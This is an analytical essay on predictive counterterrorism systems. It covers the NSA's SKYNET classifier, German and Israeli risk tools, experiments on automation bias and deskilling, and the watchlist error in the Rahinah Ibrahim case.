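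The NSA had data on seven known couriers (strictly, seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity). For each courier in turn, it trained a classifier to tell the other six from ordinary phone users, then checked whether the classifier could find the one left out. The comparison group was 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which the NSA assumed all belonged to harmless people. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

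Across 55 million phones, that rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if we assume there were 1,000, the classifier would flag 500 of them, and about 0.5 per cent of all flagged phones would belong to couriers. Elsewhere in the slides, the NSA reported a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, again at a 50 per cent miss rate, after adding training data from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". That rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms, and about 10 per cent of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. For most flagged phones to belong to couriers, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.0009 per cent, or one harmless phone in 110,000.

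| Assumed number of real couriers | Share of flags that are real, at 0.18% false alarms | Share of flags that are real, at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

The NSA's error rates are very uncertain. With only seven couriers, a threshold that misses half of them has to sit at or near the middle courier's score, so the false alarm rate depends largely on one man's phone habits. Finding four of the seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 18 and 90 per cent. The 0.008 per cent false alarm rate means eight phones in 100,000, and if Pakistan really had 1,000 couriers, one of those eight phones might well have belonged to a courier. Because all seven couriers served the same leadership, the test gave some evidence about finding another member of a known network but little about finding an unknown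 network.

The comparison group also mattered. The NSA's first method measured how much each phone differed from the average courier's. In early experiments its error rate was 10 to 20 per cent, at the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common. It did much worse when the NSA compared the couriers' phones only with phones that had stayed in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told Ars Technica the assessment was worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. The NSA did keep each courier it tested out of the training data, but the objection may still apply to the 100,000 random phones, because the slides don't show whether the NSA trained the classifier on the same phones it later scored. This type of classifier can nearly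 memorise its training examples, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* adds that the NSA does not appear to have tried the classifier on new data.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The NSA thought that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide gave his number in TIDE, a US government database of more than a million names with suspected links to terrorism, and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. The NSA declined to explain the label, and Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and his work required him to go where they were and to phone people who knew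 them. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and to stay out of the details of how it was run.

SKYNET may well have measured Zaidan's behaviour correctly. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda can have travel and phone patterns much like a courier's, and metadata don't record the reasons for them. The NSA nevertheless used him as an example of the program's success. He already had a watchlist number, so an analyst would have seen two records against him, the watchlist entry and the SKYNET score. If both were based on his reporting contacts, treating them as separate evidence would have meant counting the same contacts twice.

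The slides show that the NSA ran the classifier on 55 million phones and looked at the top of the ranking. It is unknown what threshold, if any, the agency used in practice. The figure of 99,000 false alarms is therefore a calculation, not a count of people the NSA treated as suspects. If the agency read only the top 500 names, for example, it could have had at most 500 false alarms.

It is also unknown whether any strike resulted from a SKYNET score. A 2016 Ars Technica article suggested a link in its title, *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but his statement does not link any death to SKYNET. Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that his place on the SKYNET list had put him on a list of people it might kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court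 for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had flagged him, but called the step to a kill list "mere speculation". Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The court dismissed his claims for lack of standing, which leaves open whether anyone on the list was targeted, and secrecy would make it very hard for a plaintiff to find such a case.

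### Whether "terrorist" is a category that a model can learn

The philosopher Adrian Yee argues that machine learning models of terrorism have three validity problems that more data will not fix. His objection would still apply to a larger test than the NSA's.

Yee doubts that terrorism is a single phenomenon. A model learns from labelled examples, so someone has to decide who counts as a terrorist, and governments and scholars have never agreed. Yee cites a review of more than 100 definitions that found that they shared, at most, the production of violence. A 2014 Saudi law counted calls for atheist thought as terrorism. A model trained on such labels will reproduce the judgement of whoever applied them. This matters less when the target is specific. "Courier for al-Qaeda's leaders" is a far clearer category than "terrorist", and Yee accepts that narrow uses of the concept can be justified.

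Models of the same phenomenon should also agree with one another, and Yee contends that two studies using satellite data on overlapping countries do not. One predicted the type of weapon used in an attack and reported 95 per cent accuracy. The other, by André Python, predicted where attacks would happen and had a false positive rate as high as 21 per cent. Because the studies predicted different things, their results do not contradict each other. Python's false positive rate is still troubling, because if one place in a hundred suffered an attack and the model predicted every attack, a 21 per cent rate would make about 95 per cent of its warnings wrong.

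Yee draws better evidence from the Global Terrorism Database, which most researchers use to train such models. The perpetrators of nearly half the attacks it records from 2002 to 2019 are unknown. A model of perpetrators can learn only from those who were identified, and they may differ from the rest.

Finally, the target can change over time. During the French Revolution, "terrorism" meant violence by the state. A model trained on examples from that period would miss most of what people now call terrorism. Yee thinks meanings can also change over much shorter periods, and when a model starts to fail, its users may be unable to tell whether it was always poor or the target has changed. Behaviour can change faster than definitions. Once couriers learn that their phones give them away, a model trained on their old habits will miss them.

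Yee concludes that agencies should not use these models to pick out members of a general class of terrorists or to forecast attacks. He accepts their use to identify particular people an agency already knows, if it has enough data. An analyst needs no theory of terrorism to judge whether a voice on a recording is bin Laden's, and the answer does not depend on anyone's politics. Yee is cautious even about this use, citing Nexus 7, a US military tool for tracking known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, which was at best 70 per cent accurate.

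Yee's distinction is sound for matching, but someone still has to decide who belongs on the list of known terrorists. Zaidan was on such a list, so a system that found his phone without error would have met Yee's condition and still led analysts to a journalist.

### Tools for people the police already know

Agencies can raise the base rate by scoring only people who have already come to their attention. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, introduced a tool that does this, RADAR-iTE, in February 2017, after Anis Amri killed twelve people at a Berlin Christmas market. It uses fixed rules to turn an officer's answers about a known Islamist into a risk level, so it is much less opaque than SKYNET. State police usually carry out the assessments, and the BKA does so in individual cases, according to a government answer to the Bundestag.

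The early results showed why police wanted such a tool. About half of the 720 people whom the authorities had classed as *Gefährder* ("endangerers") were not particularly dangerous, according to German media reports cited in DW's *How dangerous are 'dangerous' German Islamists?*. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten of the 720 would go on to attack and that the tool put nine of them in the more dangerous half. Then 2.5 per cent of that half would be future attackers, compared with 0.3 per cent of the other half. That difference would be a good reason to move surveillance teams to the more dangerous half, but not to lock anybody up.

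The number of people RADAR-iTE rated dangerous does not show whether the tool is anywhere near that accurate, because it does not measure how many of them were dangerous. Clesle et al. (2024) compared nine instruments for assessing extremists, including RADAR-iTE, and found that data on predictive validity were seldom available. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools* (2025), a systematic review, found that every study in its sample was retrospective. Assessors rated people after the outcome was known, which makes warning signs easy to see. Many studies were case studies or had very small samples, and nearly all used publicly available data. The review concluded that no study had tested whether a tool could forecast violence, and that the evidence did not justify recommending one tool over another.

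*Killing All Infidels* provides better evidence because it includes a comparison group. It used the prosecution files of 48 people who carried out Islamist attacks in Germany, and compared them with 52 people who had "leaked", meaning that they gave away an interest in violence, but had not attacked. Of the attackers, 96 per cent had leaked, over about a year on average. The researchers built a risk tool, LATERAN-IT, from differences in how the two groups leaked. However, the study cannot show what share of people who leak go on to attack, because the researchers chose groups of nearly equal size. That share could be tiny. Much of the leaking also happened face to face, where software that reads social media would miss it.

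Without these tools, officers often rely on intuition. Rettenberger (2016) wrote that decades of research had found predictions based only on intuition and personal experience to be very inaccurate. In his view, structured assessment reduces the trade-off between false positives and misses but never removes it.

### Israel's lone-attacker algorithm

*Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (Ramati, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a predictive counterterrorism algorithm in use. Nery Ramati, a lawyer, encountered it in February 2016 while defending a 19-year-old Palestinian in an Israeli military court. The police had asked the young man about planning an attack, but he was charged with incitement over five Facebook posts with between five and twenty likes each. When Ramati protested, the judge remarked that it was "an artificial intelligence case". Ramati reconstructed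 the program from interviews with retired agents, published accounts and indictments that he obtained after winning a freedom of information case in Israel's Supreme Court.

The Israeli Security Agency (ISA) built the tool after a wave of stabbings, shootings and car attacks by young Palestinians who did not belong to any organisation. It narrowed the search to about 200,000 people, mainly by sex, age (16 to 25), social media use and lack of affiliation, and trained the model on data about more than 100 earlier attackers. From January 2016 the tool ranked people using their posts, phone locations, camera images and other records. ISA agents reviewed the names and decided whether to watch, warn or arrest each person. One retired agent recalled that the tool kept producing about twenty names whether the situation was tense or calm. Any system that flags the highest-ranked people will keep producing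 names in this way, and its share of false positives grows as the threat declines.

These were favourable conditions. If 100 of the 200,000 were future attackers, the base rate would be one in 2,000, far higher than the one in 55,000 assumed for SKYNET. Even so, if a tool flagged 2,000 people, including half of the attackers, 97.5 per cent of those flagged would not be attackers. The tool would also miss some attackers by design, because 7 per cent of attackers in the period were over 25 and 5 per cent were women. The training examples were also flawed, because some of the "attackers" had carried a knife to a checkpoint and told their interrogators that they only wanted to get arrested.

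Israeli officials called the tool a great success. The head of the ISA credited it with stopping 1,100 possible attackers, while another senior official estimated hundreds over three years. The retired agent said the total depended on whether it included every warning call or only arrests. Ramati thinks the ISA probably did not use a control group. The ISA could have used one without leaving anyone unwatched, by mixing the files of randomly chosen men with those of flagged men and asking agents to judge them all without knowing which were which.

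According to the retired agents, the tool identified about 2,000 people, and prosecutors charged about 5 per cent of them. Ramati attributed 104 indictments to the tool. None contained evidence of a planned attack, such as a weapon, farewell letter, confession or witness to a plan, although the ISA usually gets confessions in more than nine cases out of ten.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Ramati had no outside source to verify which indictments came from the tool. He looked only at incitement cases that mentioned Facebook, and he removed those in which someone else had testified against the defendant before the arrest. If police found a flagged man with a weapon, he might have faced a graver charge and not appeared in the sample, though 104 is close to 5 per cent of 2,000, which suggests there were few such cases. Even if 2.5 per cent of the people charged had been real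 attackers, a sample of 104 would contain none about 7 per cent of the time by chance. However, the ISA said it arrested only the people it considered most dangerous, so that group should have contained a higher proportion of attackers than the flagged group as a whole.

The number of attacks also doesn't clearly show whether the tool worked. It peaked at 601 in October 2015 and had already fallen to 237 by December, before the ISA switched the tool on. Ramati compared the periods before and after and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.16). Even a significant difference would have been weak evidence for the tool, because the army was also arresting online inciters and punishing attackers' families at the time. Ramati estimates that the ISA would have done about as well by approaching 2,000 politically active young men at random. This is an untested judgement, but the officials'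 claims rest on no better evidence.

### When a weak score can still help

Defenders of such systems can argue that a score can be useful even if it is wrong about most people. Nextgov compares SKYNET to the software that businesses use to find sales leads, and a salesperson may be satisfied with closing one deal in ten calls. The NSA's slides contain some support for this argument. Six of the 100 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, 46 times the average of 0.13 expected in a random 100. This shows that the scores matched analysts' earlier suspicions, but not that those suspicions were correct. Some of the match may also be circular, because the extra training data came from the agency's own reports.

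Ranking leads works when following up takes little effort and does little harm to the person flagged. Nine in ten people flagged at the NSA's lower false alarm rate would be harmless, assuming there are 1,000 couriers. That might be tolerable if an analyst spends ten minutes on each file, but it would be indefensible if the follow-up were an arrest or a missile strike. The agency also has to keep looking at people with low scores, or the half of the couriers whom the classifier missed will become harder to find.

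The results of the follow-up must also reach the people who maintain the model. The American national security blog emptywheel argues that drone strikes fail as a test here, because the United States often did not know exactly whom it had killed and dismissed many of the dead as legitimate targets. The ISA's agents did feed their decisions back into the tool, but these were ratings of how relevant each name seemed to them. A model trained on such ratings learns to predict what agents find suspicious, which may not be what attackers do.

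Most importantly, the follow-up has to rest on evidence that the classifier did not use. Suppose analysts check the roughly 4,900 phones that the better SKYNET classifier would flag against such evidence, from informants and documents. If they recognise 90 per cent of the couriers and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the harmless users, their suspects are 450 couriers and 220 harmless people, so 67 per cent are couriers. If they only reread the same metadata, and trust the score enough to confirm half of the harmless users, their suspects include 2,200 harmless people alongside the same 450 couriers, and the share of couriers falls to 17 per cent.

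## Experiments on people who rely on machine advice

With most security algorithms, a person makes the formal decision and serves as a second check on the machine. If officers tend to accept the machine's output, the correlation r between their errors and the machine's is high, and their review mostly adds delay.

Psychologists call over-reliance on machine advice automation bias, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a border officer detains a traveller because of a false match. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an officer accepts an altered passport because the screen shows no alert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and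 how accountable people are for their decisions, so no single figure describes it.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

Earlier experiments mostly used small American samples, and few concerned military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using three features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In each timed round, they gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change their answer.

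The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with quiz questions and questions about what participants had heard, used and programmed. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice.

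| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot have learned when to question it. But many participants had good reason to change their answers after hearing another opinion, since the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

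Among participants with the least background in AI, only about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, roughly what changing answers blindly would achieve. Among those with the most background, the figure was nearly 70 per cent. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

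### West Point cadets

The original 2022 survey tested members of the public, who do not identify aircraft professionally. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, people could tell whether the advice was right by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

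The cadets therefore accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve, which is encouraging, but it is less clear why they did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped, including its teaching about AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the follow-up does not directly support the curve in the original study. However, its statistical model was not designed to detect a curve and covered only 870 rounds.

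Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, because participants never had to decide whether to act when the machine gave no alert.

### What the screen leaves out

Screening systems raise no alert for most travellers. If there were ten plotters among a million travellers, a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999 per cent of them, and an officer would soon learn to trust the absence of an alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be more likely to overlook a threat that the system has missed when threats are rarer.

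In *Above the law* (2023), the law professor Shiri Krebs argues that people watching live aerial video focus on what it shows and overlook anything outside the frame or beyond what the sensor can detect, because nothing on the screen marks what is missing. She draws on four US and Israeli military investigations of attacks that killed civilians, and on other researchers' experiments.

In one of the experiments she cites, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods put people in charge of a simulated emergency and gave them continuous aerial imagery along with spoken messages and written data. Nearly all missed important changes that appeared only in the messages or data. Oron-Gilad and Parmet tested soldiers on patrol with and without live video from an unmanned vehicle a few dozen metres ahead. Those with the video were slower to get their bearings and to respond to threats, and reported a heavier workload.

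In *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism*, Krebs (2021) cites Ashley Deeks's point that if a system does not mark a target as protected, a commander may treat that as approval to attack it. Krebs also reports that the crew that struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 had taken off without a properly updated no-strike list.

Krebs also describes anchoring, in which people start from an initial value or belief and adjust it too little as they get new evidence. Her example in Articles of War's *Through the Drone Looking Glass* is a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. American forces had information that attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla near the airport. They found such a car and, despite having eight hours of drone footage, read everything its driver did as confirmation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

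Branch, Park and Hegdé (2022), in *Heuristic Vetoing*, tested how people recognise camouflaged objects and found that an anchor could override the information in the image. A risk score at the top of a traveller's file could have the same effect, particularly if officers take it for a measurement. Krebs (2021) argues in *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* that people often see predictive outputs as objective and complete, which hides the guesswork that went into them.

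Krebs calls her evidence from the investigations anecdotal. She chose operations that had gone wrong, so they illustrate how such errors happen but not how often. She does not claim that commanders would decide better without the images.

### Explanations, reliability labels and time pressure

A common proposal is to give users an explanation of the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that audit software, summarizes tests of this on people and reports mixed results. Explanations can make people rely on AI more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer who learns that a watchlist match rests on a surname and a birth date can compare both with the passport in seconds. But if the explanation for a risk score is "route and payment pattern", the officer has nothing to compare it with and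 may simply find the score more convincing. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with the most opaque systems.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn's task also had participants decide first, so their results may understate automation bias at a border, where the flag is often the only reason an officer looks at the traveller.

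Information about reliability had a modest effect. In the nine-country experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by 1.7 percentage points. Participants who had done worst in practice, and so most needed this information, took the AI's advice about equally often under either description. The cadets responded more, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues had set the advice to be right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label carried no information, yet they read the cadets' response to it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a label helps only when it is accurate, and in practice the supplier may have done the testing.

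The evidence on time pressure is fairly weak. In the harder rounds, Horowitz and Kahn cut the time for a first answer from 10 seconds to 7 and completely hid one of the aircraft's features. Participants took the AI's advice 3.5 percentage points more often, but either change could have caused this, and relying on advice is sensible when the picture doesn't contain the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases such as the reviews of Lavender's output that reportedly took seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting of these reviews was probably wrong.

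### Loss of skill

A person can correct a machine, or take over when it fails, only if they can still do the job themselves. Krebs argues that an aircrew trained to rely on a sensor may make worse judgments once the sensor is damaged. The best measurements of this loss of skill come from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one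 in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists season and patient mix as possible explanations, and its search found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the additional growths missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

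A later Norwegian trial found no overall loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of patients before they had the software and in 30.0 per cent after they stopped using it. Six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

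The two results are compatible because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people work unaided again. This is only partly reassuring for a security agency, because an outage resembles the Polish case. Officers who normally have the system must suddenly manage without it, and they don't have months to readjust.

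The Polish figures also show how an aid can improve an institution's average performance while making it more vulnerable to losing the aid. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was on. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the software and lose 6 without it, their average detection rate rises as long as the software works more than about 43 per cent of the time, but they do worse than before they had it whenever it is off.

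The 6-point figure does not apply to border control. The doctors found an adenoma in about a quarter of their patients, and laboratories could confirm what they had removed. Most border officers will never knowingly meet a terrorist, so they have little skill at spotting one, and their agency cannot measure any decline in that skill. The comparison is closer for checking documents and comparing faces, which officers do every day and agencies can test.

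### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting an algorithm that is more reliable than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

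Frequent false alarms are a common reason people distrust a system's alerts, according to *Trusting the Tool*. False alarms are hard to avoid in counterterrorism. If nine in ten flagged people are harmless, an officer who dismisses every alert will be right nine times out of ten. The same officer could therefore trust the system too little when it flags someone and too much when it doesn't, and both habits lead to missed threats.

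The cadet study's figures for aversion are hard to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. However, the number of rounds they counted matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

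Professionals' stated views of algorithms are also a poor guide to how they will use them. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues ran three survey experiments with law enforcement and legal professionals, who expressed scepticism about algorithms but were still willing to use them in their decisions.

The colonoscopy studies show that people can do better with machines than alone. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of patients when they used the software, up from 31.9 per cent before. The experienced doctors did not improve, and Pedersen and colleagues think this may be partly because those doctors disliked the software.

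Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to outperform both. In classifying pictures of birds, for example, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A reviewer therefore adds most when they know something the machine does not, so an officer who sees only the machine's output is unlikely to add much.

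### Rare, secret and high-stakes decisions

Laboratory tasks have to use frequent events, because waiting for rare ones would take years. Horowitz and Kahn's participants received wrong advice about half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Rarity alone makes people worse at searching. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, and terrorists are far rarer than one in a hundred.

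The participants also had little at stake. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. An officer may face an inquiry after overriding an alert about a man who later kills people, or may help to kill a family by approving a strike on the wrong house. Fear of blame could make people check the machine's advice more carefully, or follow it because that is easier to defend. An online survey using aircraft pictures cannot show which effect is stronger. Participants also practised with immediate feedback, whereas an officer who lets a traveller go seldom learns whether that was right. An agency could run realistic trials on its own staff, but secrecy might keep the results from outsiders.

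Organisations can also produce the same errors even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. The cadets and the public worked alone, so their error rates do not measure what happens when several people review the same output in turn. If a consular officer, an airline and a border officer each independently accepted 8.3 per cent of wrong flags, all three would accept about one wrong flag in 1,750. If the airline and the border officer simply followed the consular officer's decision, all three would accept about one in twelve.

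## Audits and court findings on watchlists and passenger screening

On 2 January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Ibrahim sued a year later, and the government fought the case for eight years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), issued after a five-day trial in December 2013, documents how one wrong entry led several institutions to fail.

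### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated Ibrahim for several watchlists. The form told him to tick the lists on which she should *not* appear, but he ticked the ones he wanted her on. He meant to put her on the State Department's visa lookout list, the selectee list (passengers who get extra screening before a flight) and lists that the United States shares with Canada and Australia. Because he left the no-fly list and a border inspection database unticked, she went on those two instead. Kelley learned of the mistake only in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath.

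The entry could reach the airport without any further mistake. The court described "a web of interlocking watchlists" centred on the Terrorist Screening Database, which had replaced the fragmented lists of 2001. The central database records which other lists should receive each person's entry, and software exports it to them. Airlines can consult the no-fly list and must refuse to carry anyone on it. The evidence behind a listing is in a separate classified database, so the airline staff and police officers at the counter could not check it.

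Kelley filled in the form backwards, and the error then spread automatically. The software matched the right woman to an existing entry, so an engineer testing the matching algorithm would have counted her arrest as a correct hit. Tests of matching accuracy can't detect this kind of error because they don't check whether the list itself is correct. A reviewer looking for blanks or misspellings would also have passed the form, because it was complete.

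When staff at the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center reviewed Ibrahim's file, they decided she should not be on the no-fly list and removed her. The correction took about a day. A Homeland Security inspector told her she could fly the next day, and she did. The same review would have prevented her arrest if staff had done it earlier.

### What the wrong entry caused

The State Department revoked Ibrahim's student visa on 31 January 2005. She learned of this in March, when she tried to fly back to the United States and was refused boarding, and she had still not been able to return by the time of the judgment. Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*, by a lawyer who had testified as an expert for Ibrahim, says the judge found that Kelley's mistake influenced the revocation. The judge, however, only listed the revocation among "suspicious adverse effects" and wrote that Ibrahim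 reasonably suspected a connection, "whether true or not".

Emails in the trial record point to a different cause. On 3 January 2005 a visa official wrote that a stack of pending visa revocations, including Ibrahim's, contained "virtually no derogatory information", meaning information tying the person to terrorism. The visa office would have had to telephone every agent to learn why the FBI was investigating each person, and in the official's experience agents did not call back promptly, if at all. The office decided that the FBI's opening an investigation was sufficient grounds to revoke a visa. In February another official explained that the idea was to revoke the visa first and resolve the issues later, and guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new one.

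If Kelley had filled in the form correctly, Ibrahim would probably have boarded her flight after extra screening. She might still have lost her visa, because he had intended to put her on the visa lookout list, and that part of the case involved no clerical error. The State Department based its decision on the FBI's suspicion without ever seeing the evidence for it.

The government refused Ibrahim new visas in 2009 and 2013. The judge read the classified information behind those refusals and found that it was separate from Kelley's nomination and, if accurate, justified them. Government lawyers had conceded that she did not threaten national security and never had, but some legal grounds for refusing a visa do not require the applicant to be dangerous. She had also been back in the central database since October 2009. The Screening Center agreed that she did not meet the usual standard of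 reasonable suspicion, but she was listed under a secret exception to it.

Her status had changed repeatedly before then. In December 2005 officials took her off the selectee list and, around the same time, added her to the Canadian and Australian lists. They removed her from the central database in September 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May. The government gave no reason at trial for either addition. The court compared an entry that persists in this way to "a bad credit report that will never go away". New entries spread automatically to other agencies, but correcting the central database did not automatically delete the copies they already held, so someone had to follow up on corrections.

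The court therefore ordered the defendant agencies to search all their databases for traces of the 2004 form, delete them or mark them as wrong, and confirm under oath that they had done so. It also ordered the government to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the no-fly list since 2005. According to Just Security, no federal court had previously ordered the government to disclose a person's watchlist status. The judge further required the government to name the specific legal ground for refusing her visas and to let her apply for a waiver, but he did not order it to admit her.

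He stressed that the case was unusually easy because the government admitted its error. If an agency deliberately lists someone based on bad information, there is no wrongly ticked box to point to. Just Security expects internal reviews to correct such listings much less often.

A smaller error occurred during the trial, when Ibrahim's elder daughter, a US citizen, was due to fly in and testify. Software matched her to a type of entry that warns officials about foreigners who may be inadmissible. Within six minutes, border officers saw that she appeared to be a citizen, and such entries cannot apply to citizens. But her booking did not list her citizenship, so the airline still received a message headed "possible no board request", and she did not make the flight. Officials corrected the record the next day.

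### The 2009 audit

Ibrahim's case cannot show how common wrong entries are, and the most detailed evidence on that is old. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) compared watchlist records with case files from FBI field offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis, and also examined some records from headquarters.

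| What the auditors checked | Number checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism investigations | 216 | In 32, the FBI had not listed one or more suspects |
| New listings | 95 | 74 were late, taking 42 days on average |
| Cases in which the agent had found a new passport number or similar detail | 12 | In 8, the agent had not updated the watchlist |
| Closed cases | 85 | 61 removals were late, and 7 people were still listed without justification |
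| People listed by the three offices under an outdated or non-terrorism case code | 101 | 59 should have come off the list |
| People listed by headquarters under such a code | 39 | For 31, the case was closed or the FBI could not say why they were listed |

Auditors found that 35 per cent of watchlist entries from the FBI (23,911 of 68,669) lacked a current terrorism case code. This became the audit's best-known figure, and the ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* argued that the audit "strongly suggests that hundreds of thousands of people are being wrongly identified". But the auditors had not measured an error rate. The FBI had replaced some of its old codes, so an entry with an outdated code could still belong on the list. For 39 of the 101 people in the field-office sample, the FBI had an open investigation or a documented reason to keep them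 listed.

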